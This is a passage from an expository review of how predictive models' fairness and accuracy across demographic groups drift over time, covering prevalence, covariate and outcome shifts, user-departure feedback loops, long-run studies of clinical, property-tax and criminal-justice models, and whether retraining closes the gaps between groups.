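Some organisations want their models to flag the same share of every group, a standard called demographic parity. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a frozen model cannot meet it both before and after a prevalence shift, except in special cases. The formula for the acceptance rate can be rewritten as f + π·(t − f), so when prevalence changes by Δπ, the acceptance rate changes by Δπ·(t − f). Two groups that start out equal stay equal only if

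Δπ₁·(t₁ − f₁) = Δπ₂·(t₂ − f₂).

This holds if the flags are worthless, with t equal to f in both groups. If the model is better than chance in both, the two changes in prevalence must be in exactly the right proportion:

Δπ₁ / Δπ₂ = (t₂ − f₂) / (t₁ − f₁).

There is no reason for disease or unemployment to follow that proportion, and if prevalence changes in only one group it is impossible.

Even identical changes in prevalence can break parity. Suppose the first group has the rates in the table (80% and 10%) and the second has a true positive rate of 62% and a false positive rate of 12%. At a prevalence of 10%, the model flags 17% of each. If prevalence rises to 30% in both, the model flags 31% of the first group and 27% of the second. To keep up, the second group's prevalence would have to rise to 38%. (Asiaee and Aryan remark that parity survives when prevalence grows by the same factor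 everywhere, but that is true only if the groups also have equal false positive rates.)

Equal predictive values are fragile for a similar reason. The odds that a flagged person is sick equal the group's odds of sickness multiplied by t/f. Two groups that start with equal predictive values keep them only if the odds of sickness change by the same factor in both.

Asiaee and Aryan checked their formulas on artificial data. As prevalence varied, the groups' combined difference in true and false positive rates stayed around 0.03, while the difference in acceptance rates ranged from near zero to more than 0.2. They also resampled census records on income, with sex as the group. An unadjusted model's acceptance rates differed by 15 percentage points when 20% of one group and 25% of the other had high incomes, and by 22 points when the shares were 8% and 45%. These tests confirm the algebra but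 do not show how often real prevalence shifts satisfy the assumption, because the resampling was designed to satisfy it.

### Where error rates do move

The assumption often fails in medicine because doctors define many conditions, such as high blood pressure, by a cut-off on a continuous scale. If everyone's blood pressure rises, more people cross the line, and those still below it are closer to it and easier to mistake for patients. This is one form of the spectrum effect, in which a test's error rates vary with the people who take it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between prevalence and one of the error rates. For each percentage-point rise in prevalence, the share of healthy people correctly cleared fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

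In the example, an effect of that size would add 2 to 10 points to the false positive rate if prevalence rose by 20 points. At the upper end, accuracy would fall to 80% instead of 87%, and predictive value would rise only to 63%. The review compared different studies, though, so a change over time at one hospital might be smaller or larger.

A covariate shift has nearly the opposite effect on the measures. The well-calibrated hospital model put 60 patients at a 5% risk of a complication, 25 at 20% and 15 at 80%, and staff flagged only the last 15. If 20 low-risk patients in one group were replaced by high-risk ones, the numbers would become 40, 25 and 35. Calibration would still be perfect, since a patient with a given risk would be just as likely to have a complication as before. But the group's true positive rate would rise from 60% to 80%, and its false positive rate from just under 4%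 to almost 11%. An auditor who compared error rates would find a new gap between this group and others, but would be wrong to conclude that the model's risk estimates had become biased.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves both halves of this contrast. A perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated under a covariate shift, provided the new inputs all lie within the range of the old ones. In a prevalence shift, the error rates and the c-statistic stay the same. Which kind of shift to expect depends on cause and effect. Age and cholesterol help to cause a future heart attack, so when a model predicts one from them, a new mix of patients is mainly a new mix of inputs. In diagnosis the disease causes the symptoms, so a new mix of patients is mainly a change in prevalence.

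Van Amsterdam tested part of this on 1,170 published re-evaluations of 342 models for heart disease. As expected, the c-statistic varied more in models that forecast an outcome than in models that diagnose one, with about eight times the variance. The evidence is thin, since only 11 of the models were diagnostic and the records had no calibration figures. Many real models also combine causes such as age with symptoms, so neither guarantee fully applies to them.

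An outcome shift, such as the one behind Liu's frozen house values, can change almost every measure. But if the inputs do not change, a frozen model flags exactly as many people as before, so someone who watched only the model's outputs would miss the shift.

The table summarises how each kind of change affects a frozen model. The first four rows describe figures for a single group, and the last row describes figures for all groups combined.

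| Kind of change | True and false positive rates | Acceptance rate | Positive predictive value | Calibration, if perfect before | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | fixed | changes | changes | fails | usually changes |
| Covariate shift | can change | can change | can change | stays perfect within the old range of inputs | can change |
| Outcome shift, same inputs | can change | fixed | can change | fails | can change |
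| Group-mix change, within one group | fixed | fixed | fixed | stays perfect | fixed |
| Group-mix change, all groups together | can change, unless the groups' rates are equal | can change | can change | stays perfect if it was perfect in every group | can change |

Tracking error rates and calibration for each group gives a clue to the cause of drift. If only calibration has worsened, a change in prevalence is a likely explanation. If only the error rates have changed, the group probably has a new mix of inputs. If both have changed, the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed, although a prevalence shift with a spectrum effect would produce the same pattern.

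### A gap that narrows because one group got worse

The gap between two groups can shrink only because the model became less accurate for the better-served group. An organisation that judges its model by the gap then has a reason not to fix the fault, since fixing it would widen the gap again.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for fairness methods that close a gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group, without helping anyone else. Drift can close a gap in the same way without anyone choosing it. If each prediction affects only the person it concerns, it is hard to see who benefits. For example, a patient whose risk estimate was always poor does not get better care when another patient's estimate becomes poor too.

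The question is harder when people compete for something scarce, such as donated livers. If scores rank the candidates, errors about one group also affect the other group's chances. Less accurate scores for the better-served group could move some of its sickest members down the list and members of the other group up. Those who moved up would benefit, but some livers would go to less urgent cases, and total deaths could rise.

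The right response also depends on why the gap narrowed. In the disease example, one group's accuracy fell from 89% to 87% only because the disease had become more common. If another group's accuracy stayed at 85%, the gap halved, but the model was still as good at telling sick people from healthy ones. Recalibration might help the first group, but if a broken data feed had caused the same fall, the feed would need fixing.

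A general decline in accuracy does not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) uses demographic and income data from American states to illustrate how a hypothetical model fitted to 2014 data could be both less accurate and less fair by 2018.

### When badly served people leave

Prices and diseases change whether or not anyone uses a model to predict them. A model can also change its own data if people who get poor results stop using it. Hashimoto and colleagues gave this feedback its first formal treatment. In each round, every group keeps a share of its users that depends on the errors they experience, and some new users arrive:

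users next round = users now × ν(R) + b.

R is the group's average loss, b is the number of newcomers, and ν(R) is the share of users who stay, which falls as R rises. The developer then refits the model to data from whoever is left. A group that shrinks has less influence on the next fit, so its errors may rise and drive out more people.

Average accuracy can also rise because users leave. Suppose the share of users who leave each round equals the error rate, and 1,000 newcomers join each of two groups per round. Each group's size then settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate, or 10,000 users if the error rate is 10%. If the second group's error rate then jumps to 25%, average accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%. As that group shrinks to 4,000 users, the average recovers to almost 86%, because the users who left are no longer counted. The model has not improved for either group.

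Groups can drift apart even when a model starts out equally accurate for both. Hashimoto and colleagues return to the two groups at −1 and +1, now equal in size, with squared penalties, so that a prediction of 0 is equally good for both. With the retention rule they chose, the strength with which a slight change in the groups' sizes changes their losses is 4, while the strength with which the flow of users pulls the sizes back is about 3.4. Because the first number is larger, any chance imbalance grows until the prediction ends up at one group's value. In a simulation with equal groups and similar initial accuracy, random variation alone was enough to cause this kind of drift. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from one of the groups, and the model performed badly for that group.

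The same team also tested a tool that suggests the next word as people type. They trained versions of it on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, mixed in different proportions, and had 1,000 paid online workers each use it to copy out tweets in one of the dialects. The workers said whether they would keep using the tool, and the researchers used their answers to simulate how the user base would change. Training that gives extra weight to the cases with the largest errors raised the share of the minority-dialect group who would stay from 70% to 85%, and slightly lowered it in the other group. The study did not observe anyone actually leaving, and because the workers were assigned a dialect, their reactions may differ from those of people who write in it.

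Equalising a measure of fairness does not necessarily stop groups from drifting apart. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, prove that if a model favours a group more as its share of users grows, and users respond to how the model treats them, then a share that starts to fall keeps falling. This can happen even when the developer requires equal acceptance rates or equal false positive rates. To keep both groups, the developer has to equalise whatever makes people leave, which might be errors in the case of speech recognition or refusals in the case of lending. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) similarly concludes that repeated retraining in general can settle into a stable state in which one group has dwindled or the gap in losses between groups has widened.

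*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines when the feedback takes hold in a recommendation system. In its model, all users with niche tastes eventually leave if the share of mainstream users exceeds a threshold, which depends on how easily the system can tell the two groups apart. If the groups' features are different enough, both groups stay whatever their sizes. The threshold can also move. In one simulated run, the system was on course to keep both groups but then lost the niche users, so an early check would have been falsely reassuring.

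Shashidhar and colleagues also have data from a commercial music service, covering about 410 million interactions between users and items. Nearly half of the listeners who mostly played niche items stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. This is evidence of unequal departure, but it does not establish that poor recommendations caused it, since niche listeners might have left because the catalogue lacked what they wanted. The full cycle of departure, refitting and further departure appears only in a simulation fitted to the logs.

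Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a limit on this mechanism. If a model is flexible enough to make a separate best prediction for every possible input, then changing how often each input appears does not change any of those predictions. For example, losing half the niche listeners would not alter the best recommendation for those who remain. The groups at −1 and +1 do badly because their model lacks this flexibility and can make only one prediction for everybody. Hardt's result assumes unlimited data and that no kind of input disappears completely. It also assumes that a given input keeps the same relation to the outcome as the mix changes, which fails if two groups look alike to the model but behave differently. A flexible model with plenty of data and informative inputs should therefore be fairly safe from this kind of feedback, but a small group remains at risk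 if the model has few records about it and no inputs that distinguish it.

Feedback can also harm people who keep using a system. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) studies tutoring software that adjusts the difficulty of its exercises to each student's estimated ability. If the software wrongly marks down correct answers from students who write non-standard English, it gives them easier exercises. The students' success on those exercises fits the low estimate, so the software's records appear to confirm its mistake. In tests of three language models as graders, the most affected model wrongly rejected these students' correct answers 5 percentage points more often than other students'. The team then simulated 10,000 students, with both groups equally able at the start. In their theoretical model, a small grading error only makes the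 exercises easier, but above a threshold, students stop learning and fall steadily further behind.

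## What long-run studies of deployed models found

To find out whether a model's error rates diverge between groups after launch, researchers need years of dated predictions, the outcomes that followed, and a record of each person's group. Some studies follow a system in live use, where its outputs affected people. In others, researchers fit a model to old records and run it on later ones, as if a hospital or court had been using it. This shows how the model's performance would have changed over time without updates, but it can't reveal feedback effects, such as poorly served users leaving, because nobody acted on the predictions.

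### Surgery in the veterans' health system

The most detailed results by group come from rebuilt models. Davis and colleagues used records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They copied the structure of the American College of Surgeons' public risk calculator and fitted three random forests (models that combine many decision trees) to operations from 2013. One model predicted death within 30 days, one predicted unplanned readmission, and one predicted pneumonia. None used race as an input.

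The team scored every model each quarter from 2014 to 2023, for all patients together, for women and men, and for Black and White patients. They kept one copy of each model frozen and gave a second copy population-level updates. A detector monitored calibration over all patients. When calibration worsened, the team used a statistical test to choose between leaving the model alone and three kinds of recalibration, favoring the mildest. Over the ten years, the death model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

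Accuracy in this study mostly reflects the number of false alarms. The team flagged patients whose predicted risk was above a fairly low threshold, 3.8% for death, and fewer than four in a hundred of those flagged died. Only about 1% of all patients died, so accuracy, which was 77.6% at the start, depends almost entirely on how many survivors were flagged.

In 2013 the models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms about women, who had fewer complications. But the share of actual cases caught was 14 points lower for women than for men with the readmission model, and 18 points lower with the pneumonia model. The models also started out slightly more accurate for Black patients than for White patients, by 2 points for death and 1.3 points for pneumonia, with no clear difference for readmission.

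Over the next ten years, overall accuracy and calibration worsened in all three frozen models, most of all in the readmission model. A hospital that monitored only the averages would have known that something was wrong, but not which patients were most affected. Those patients differed depending on which outcome the model predicted.

| Measure | Gap in 2013 | Frozen model, 2014–2023 | With population-level updates |
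|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia accuracy, by race | Black patients 1.3 points ahead | fell for both, faster for Black patients | better for both, gap not closed |
| Readmission accuracy, by race | no clear gap | gap stable | gap stable |
| Death accuracy, by sex | women 12.5 points ahead | gap grew | gap grew less |
| Readmission accuracy, by sex | women 9.6 points ahead | gap grew | gap returned to near its first size |
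| Pneumonia accuracy, by sex | women 9 points ahead | gap grew | no significant effect |
| Pneumonia calibration error, by sex | women 0.4 points worse, possibly by chance | gap narrowed as men's error grew | gap stable, and larger than in the frozen model |

Davis and colleagues describe a growing gap in accuracy by race for only one outcome, pneumonia. Accuracy was initially higher for Black patients but declined faster for them. For the gap to have grown as reported, the initial difference must have reversed and become larger. Updating raised accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap, since recalibration treats all patients with the same predicted risk alike.

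By contrast, the readmission model's gaps by race held steady with or without updates, apart from a rise in the calibration gap in 2023. Errors showed no lasting divergence even though the data changed unequally for a time. Readmission was more common among Black patients than White patients, particularly between 2016 and 2020.

The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three frozen models. Accuracy fell for both, but it fell more for men, who were already behind. In the pneumonia model, men's calibration also worsened while women's held steady, which narrowed the calibration gap because men had started slightly ahead.

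The averages closely matched that decline because men had 91% of the operations. Women's accuracy fell less than the averages suggest. The changing mix of patients also had a small effect. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and because accuracy was 9 to 12.5 points higher for women, that shift would add only 0.35 to 0.5 points to the average.

Updates improved overall performance more reliably than they narrowed the gaps between groups. They stabilized overall calibration in the death and pneumonia models without restoring accuracy, and restored both in the readmission model. Without updates, the readmission model caught a growing share of readmissions but raised more false alarms, as happens when a model flags more and more people. Updating reversed this pattern, and the share of readmissions caught ended up below its 2013 level.

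For pneumonia, updating improved calibration for both sexes but more for men, which restored the calibration gap that drift had been closing. The article is inconsistent about whether updating affected the accuracy gap between the sexes. According to the results section, it did not, and the statistical test supports this, but according to the discussion, updating reduced some of the drift in that gap.

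Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not correct for the number of trends they tested. They list ten measures for three outcomes, two pairs of groups and two versions of each model, which makes 120 possible trends in gaps. At their significance threshold of 0.01, chance would produce about one apparent trend in 120. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could explain any single result.

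The trend tests also fit a straight line through a period that includes 2020, when the pandemic disrupted outcome rates, so they cannot separate gradual drift from a sudden break. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* is better designed for this. It follows a risk score in live use across the same health system and measures the change from 2016 to 2018 separately from the change between 2019 and 2020.

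The surgical study also left out smaller racial groups. Native American patients had 11,396 operations in the ten years of testing, or about 290 a quarter. At the overall rate of pneumonia, that is about seven cases a quarter, too few to show whether the model was getting worse at finding pneumonia in this group. Doctors did not use any of these three models to treat patients.

### House values that stay fixed while prices move

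Property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, depends on the value the county assessor assigns to each home. The assessor revalues a third of the county each year, so a home usually keeps its official value for three years while its market price changes. Liu compares official values with the prices of homes that sold, using each sale price as the correct answer for checking a system in live use. The main sample has 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022, and further results cover 2015 to 2025.

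Liu compares cheap homes with expensive ones, and neighbourhoods with each other. For each sale, Liu divides the official value by the sale price. If cheap homes have higher ratios than expensive ones, their owners pay more tax for each dollar their homes are worth. The *price slope* measures how the logarithm of this ratio changes with the logarithm of the price, and it would be near zero if cheap and expensive homes had similar ratios. In 2017 the slope in the southern suburbs was −0.46. At that slope, a home that sells for twice as much as another has a ratio about 27% lower.

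House prices then nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022 in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods, and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Although the county was still using its 2017 values, the slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38. At a slope of −0.38, doubling the price lowers the ratio by about 23%.

A made-up example shows why the slope moved. Suppose the county values one home at $100,000 and another at $400,000, and they would sell for $80,000 and $500,000. Their ratios of assessed value to sale price are 1.25 and 0.80. If the first home's price rises by half, to $120,000, and the second's by a tenth, to $550,000, while the county's values stay the same, the ratios become 0.83 and 0.73. The cheaper home is still valued at a higher fraction of its price, but the gap is much smaller. Its owner's share of the tax has not changed, but that share is fairer than it was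 because the home is now worth more.

Drift therefore reduced unfairness at first, mostly between neighbourhoods. Liu computes a separate slope for neighbourhood averages. In the southern suburbs this slope rose from −0.23 under the 2017 values to −0.05 by 2020, and reached +0.05 by 2022, when the cheaper neighbourhoods were no longer the over-assessed ones. The overall slope stayed clearly negative because of differences among homes in the same neighbourhood. Some of those differences are an artefact of the method, because a home that happens to sell for less than it is worth looks over-assessed even if its official value is correct.

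Falling prices can have the reverse effect. Liu cites Hodge and colleagues (2017), who found that Detroit's property values fell faster than its assessments, and that assessments became much higher relative to market value for cheap homes than for expensive ones.

Cook County was also changing how it valued homes, replacing simple regressions and undocumented manual adjustments with a machine-learning model and more detailed location data. It introduced the new system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu estimates the effect in each region by comparing that region's change in slope with the change elsewhere in the county over the same quarters.

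In Chicago, where the slope had been about −0.43, the new system raised it by about 0.22, which removed roughly half of the over-assessment of cheap homes relative to expensive ones. The average error fell from 40% to 28%. Liu puts the gain at about $660 a year for the owner of a $200,000 home relative to the owner of a $543,000 one, if the whole change came as a cut for the cheaper home. The new system had no detectable effect on the slope in the southern suburbs, where it had once been nearly the same as Chicago's.

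Much of the difference came from price changes. A revaluation replaces the old official values with new predictions for every home, so the improvement depends on how unfair the old values have become. In the southern suburbs, rising prices had already removed the unfairness between neighbourhoods, so there was little for the new model to correct.

The end of the price boom also skewed the new model's values. Resale prices in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods rose by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, but only 4% in 2023, against 6% in the most expensive ones. The model had valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached, and its values were too high where growth had been fastest. If one southern neighbourhood's prices had been rising ten percentage points a year faster than another's, its homes were valued about 3% higher relative to their sale prices. In Chicago in 2021,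 where prices in fast-growing neighbourhoods kept rising, the same difference in past growth left values about 8% lower relative to sale prices. Studying only one of these regions would have led to the wrong conclusion about the model in the other, so Liu argues that audits should follow the market.

The southern figures also show that an average can stay level while every group changes, in this case for the better. The average error was 26.7% under both the 2020 and the 2023 values, but within each price tier the 2023 values were one to two percentage points more accurate. The cheapest tier, whose error is about twice the average, had grown from 21% to 28% of sales. That shift alone would have raised the average error by roughly two points, enough to cancel the improvement.

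Liu's causal claims are less certain than the price movements behind them. The study compares only three regions. In a test that accounts for this, the probability of a gain as large as Chicago's arising by chance is 3% or 8%, depending on the specification, and the probability for the contrast between Chicago and the southern suburbs is 11%. Chicago's 2021 system also included an extra adjustment designed to protect cheap homes. The county later dropped it, but a 2024 revaluation without it still achieved about 70% of the flattening. All the results describe homes that sold, which may differ from those that did not.

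### A generation with fewer arrests

Courts use risk scores to estimate who is likely to be arrested, and the records behind such scores can be many years old. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, tested how well models trained on one generation predict outcomes for the next. Their data cover 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They fitted models to those born between 1979 and 1988, using facts about each person's childhood, family and neighbourhood to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, and then applied the same models to people born in the mid-1990s.

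Arrests became much less common between the two generations. The models were well calibrated for the older generation, but for the younger one a simple model overestimated the probability of arrest by about 89%, and a model with 35 inputs by 56%. They also ranked younger people less accurately. The c-statistic fell from 0.73 to 0.67 for the simple model and from 0.73 to 0.71 for the larger one. On average, only 53% of the young people the old models ranked in the riskiest quarter were also in the riskiest quarter under models fitted to the younger generation.

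The overestimate appeared in every racial group. In the simple model, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 22% for White and other participants, 25% for Latino participants and 30% for Black participants. The model was initially well calibrated for all three groups, so the gap between them developed later. The proportional error was smallest for Black participants. Each group had between 242 and 424 members, split across two generations, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. They also do not show which group would be harmed most, because the same proportional error adds more percentage points for people with a higher predicted risk.

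The gap between generations is clearer. A court that uses one old model on a 20-year-old and a 35-year-old on the same day would probably overestimate the younger person's risk by more. The average error across all defendants would combine both groups and change slowly as younger people replaced older ones. However, the study tested models built for research on a sample of the general population, not on a court's caseload.

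Correcting for the lower arrest rate would not have been enough, because the relationship between the risk factors and arrest had also changed, which is called an outcome shift. Other things being equal, having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower chance of arrest in the older generation but a higher chance in the younger one. Growing up with a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor of arrest.

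Including arrests at age 17 or 18 as an input reduced the overestimate but did not remove it, and adding more neighbourhood data had no effect. Leaving out drug arrests, which depend heavily on police discretion, changed almost nothing. In an earlier analysis of the same people, changes in behaviour and in policing contributed about equally to the fall in arrests. A score that overestimates arrests may therefore not be equally wrong about crime.

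Real risk tools usually predict less than seven years ahead and rely more on criminal records. Montana and colleagues tested a model closer to these tools, using arrests between ages 17 and 21 to predict arrests between ages 22 and 24, and found a similar bias. Long gaps between updates are also realistic. New York City's 2003 tool for predicting whether defendants would miss court dates stayed in use without an update until 2020.

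### Checks on systems in live use

Among studies of systems that make decisions about people directly, the one that came closest to a null result examined CHARTwatch, a hospital early-warning tool. CHARTwatch estimates whether a patient on a general medical ward is about to die or need intensive care, and alerts staff, who then follow a set procedure. *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model* (Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2025) compared a period before the tool's launch with about the first year and a half of use, from late 2020 to mid-2022.

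The true positive rate was broadly similar across age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood groups. The tool raised more false alarms about the oldest patients than about younger ones, but false alarms did not differ meaningfully between the other groups. In-hospital deaths among patients not in palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, but the change was not statistically significant within any single group.

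The share of homeless patients with a new order recording their wishes about resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. Staff were supposed to discuss these wishes after an alert, which may have made up for conversations that homeless patients had been missing. Accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this change, because they don't measure what staff do after an alert.

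CHARTwatch provides weaker evidence about drift than about fairness because it covers only two periods, and a year and a half may be too short for a model's performance to degrade. The hospital also lacked reliable data on individual patients' race and language, and there were too few deaths to examine combined groups such as older homeless patients.

A longer record could come from PATTERN, which estimates the risk that people in US federal prisons will reoffend. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Department of Justice, commissions a public review of the tool every year and has published at least four. The institute reports that PATTERN predicts reoffending well within each of five racial and ethnic groups. But relative to White people, some of its scales overpredict general reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people, and some underpredict violent reoffending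 by Black people and Native American men. These gaps could have existed since launch, so establishing drift would require comparing them across successive reviews and allowing for any changes to the tool in between.

Other long-run studies give no results by group. Yang, Karstens and colleagues, in *AI Gone Astray*, rebuilt models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from the kinds of data that two commercial products use. They trained the models on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients up to 2019. The worst model's c-statistic fell from 0.73 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Much of the fall came from the hospital's switch in 2015 to a new set of diagnosis codes, which were absent from the training data. Without diagnosis codes as inputs, the fall was only about 0.05. Such a switch could plausibly hurt predictions more for patients with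 many recorded illnesses, but Yang and colleagues report results only for all patients combined.

### How the results sort

The table sorts the cases with enough information by what happened to the average and to the gap.

| Average | Gap or group | Case | Live system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fell | gap widened | accuracy of the pneumonia model by race, and of all three surgical models by sex (Davis and colleagues) | no |
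| fell | gap opened, perhaps by chance | calibration of arrest predictions by race (Montana and colleagues) | no |
| fell | gap held | accuracy of the readmission model by race (Davis and colleagues) | no |
| fell | gap narrowed | calibration of the pneumonia model by sex (Davis and colleagues) | no |
| held | every price tier improved | southern Cook County, 2020 to 2023 values (Liu) | yes |
| held | a group fell | none | – |

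The years before 2020 in southern Cook County don't fit neatly into any of these rows. The gap between cheap and expensive homes narrowed while every official value stayed fixed. For that period, Liu reports the slope but no matching series for average error.

None of these studies records a live system whose average accuracy held steady while one group's accuracy fell. This pattern is the main worry about relying on averages, but examples of it are mostly hypothetical or simulated. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hypothetical credit model whose accuracy holds steady while the gap in approval rates grows. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues produced a similar pattern in accuracy by altering census data.

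The closest measured case is the pneumonia model with updates. Its updating system monitored overall calibration and kept it stable for ten years, while the accuracy gap between Black and White patients continued to grow. A hospital that tracked only overall calibration would have seen nothing wrong. If it had also tracked average accuracy, it would have had a warning, because average accuracy had not recovered.

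The empty row is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because these studies mostly examined groups large enough to affect an average noticeably. Averages are least informative about the smallest groups, such as the Native American patients, who had under 1% of the operations. Davis and colleagues had too few of these patients' records to assess them.

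## Whether retraining closes the gap

Updating the surgical models stabilized their overall calibration but had mixed effects on the gaps between groups, and it widened one gap that drift had been narrowing. This is unsurprising, because no step of a population-level update targets any particular group.

### How a population-level update works

An alarm usually triggers a refit on recent data. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a typical rule for a tool that predicted whether hospital patients with Covid-19 would survive. After every 500 patients, the developers compared predictions with outcomes for the latest 2,000. They updated the model if the calibration index, the average distance between predicted and observed risk, exceeded three percentage points.

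The index compares predictions with outcomes among patients who have similar predicted risks, regardless of group. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients at every level of risk, and predictions for everyone else remain correct, the group's predicted risks could be wrong by almost 30 points without triggering an update.

If the alarm goes off, the window may contain too little data about the group for retraining. Among 2,000 patients, a group that makes up 1% has 20 members, and if one in ten dies, the developers have two deaths to learn from. A longer window contains more cases but also older ones. The detector in the surgical study automatically selected a window to reflect current performance across all patients. If one group's circumstances changed later than everyone else's, such a window would include outdated records from that group.

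A full refit minimises average loss over the training window, so each group's influence depends on its share of the records. Many developers instead keep the model and recalibrate it, adjusting its predictions with a simple formula. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that recalibration worked better than refitting when updates were frequent, probably because a refit estimates more parameters and so needs more data.

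The mildest recalibration changes only the model's intercept. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* does this by fitting a single constant, α, to recent outcomes:

log-odds of the new prediction = α + log-odds of the old prediction.

The log-odds of a risk p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so adding α to it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Fitting α sets that factor so that the total number of predicted cases equals the total number observed.

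Suppose a model predicts surgical complications for 9,000 patients in a large group and 1,000 in a small one. In each group, half the patients have a predicted risk of 20% and half 50%, and these predictions are correct. A new treatment then halves the odds of a complication in the large group but does not reach the small one.

| | Lower-risk half | Higher-risk half | Complications, large group | Complications, small group |
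|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prediction | 20% | 50% | 3,150 | 350 |
| Actual, large group | 11% | 33% | 2,000 | – |
| Actual, small group | 20% | 50% | – | 350 |
| Prediction after the update | 12% | 35% | 2,115 | 235 |

The pooled fit gives an α of about −0.61, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.54. After the update, the model predicts 115 too many complications in the large group, down from 1,150. In the small group, where the old predictions were exactly right, the new ones are 115 too low.

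If the hospital gives extra monitoring to patients with a predicted risk above 40%, the update ends that monitoring for all 500 higher-risk patients in the small group, though half of them will have a complication. The overall calibration index falls from 0.115 to about 0.001, so the update looks like a complete success. If the treatment had reached only the small group, the index would have risen only to 0.013, and the Covid-19 tool's rule would not have triggered an update.

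### Retraining a diabetes model

A full refit could avoid this problem if the model's inputs showed who had received the treatment and the small group had enough records. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, tested how refitting affects groups in practice. They used four public datasets covering 496 Americans under 20 with type 1 diabetes, whose glucose monitors supplied about 11,300 weekly records. The model predicted high-risk weeks, defined as those with more than three episodes of very high blood sugar lasting at least three hours.

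The team divided each dataset into six batches by date and simulated four policies: never retraining, retraining on the latest batch only, retraining on a random sample of past data about the size of one batch, and retraining on all past data. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, and the range of average c-statistics.

| | Never | Latest batch | Random sample | All past data |
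|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap by sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Gap by age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Gap by caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Gap by caregiver's income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| Overall c-statistic | 0.59–0.62 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.64–0.65 |

Retraining on all past data improved the overall ranking and narrowed all four gaps, though gaps of 12 to 17 points remained. Other measures were less favourable, and the gap in c-statistics by caregiver's education grew from 0.07 to 0.10 under the same policy.

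The averages reported by Bilionis and colleagues do not support their statement that retraining on only the latest batch consistently widened disparities. That policy produced the smallest gap in true positive rates between the sexes, and compared with never retraining, it widened only the gap by age. It gave a worse model than retraining on a random sample of about the same size, possibly because the latest batch drew on fewer children and so had less variety.

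The evidence is limited because each batch contained only about 17 to 30 children. Each child also appeared in only one batch, so differences between batches reflect different children as well as different dates.

An update can also change individual predictions without changing average accuracy. Between consecutive model versions, up to 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk. The team also measured arbitrariness, which is how often models fitted to different random resamples of the same records disagree about a case. Arbitrariness was lowest, at 0.07 or 0.08, when the model was retrained on all past data, compared with 0.10 or 0.11 for never retraining and 0.11 for retraining on only the latest batch.

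Predictions switched often for 5.4% of children from lower-income families and 3.6% of those from higher-income families. The figures were 4.2% for older children and 1.3% for younger ones. In a sample this size, these differences amount to a handful of children.

One possible safeguard is for the model to withhold predictions about unusual cases and leave those cases to a doctor. When the team tried this, the model withheld predictions more often for children from families with less income or education. Withholding predictions narrowed the gaps between income groups in one dataset but widened the gap in true positive rates between age groups in another.

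### Auditing an update

An organisation that updates its model will want to know whether a gap is smaller than it would have been without the update. Ceross and Zhu studied an audit that runs the updated model and the frozen original on the same new labelled cases in each period. The audit estimates

D = average over periods of (|updated model's gap| − |frozen model's gap|),

where the vertical bars mean the size of the gap regardless of which group is ahead. A negative D means that updating reduced the gap on average.

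The model histories were simulated, so the true D was known and each audit's conclusion could be checked against it. Each audit produced a 95% interval for D. The conclusion was a reduction if the whole interval was below −0.5 percentage points, an increase if it was all above +0.5, and a negligible difference if it was all between those values. Otherwise the audit was inconclusive.

In one setting, where the data drifted differently for the two groups, Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 audits of true positive rates. Each audit used 1,250 cases in each of ten periods. The table compares three ways of calculating the interval.

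| Interval | Contained the true D | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive | Wrong, as a share of conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Basic, smaller resamples | 78.6% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

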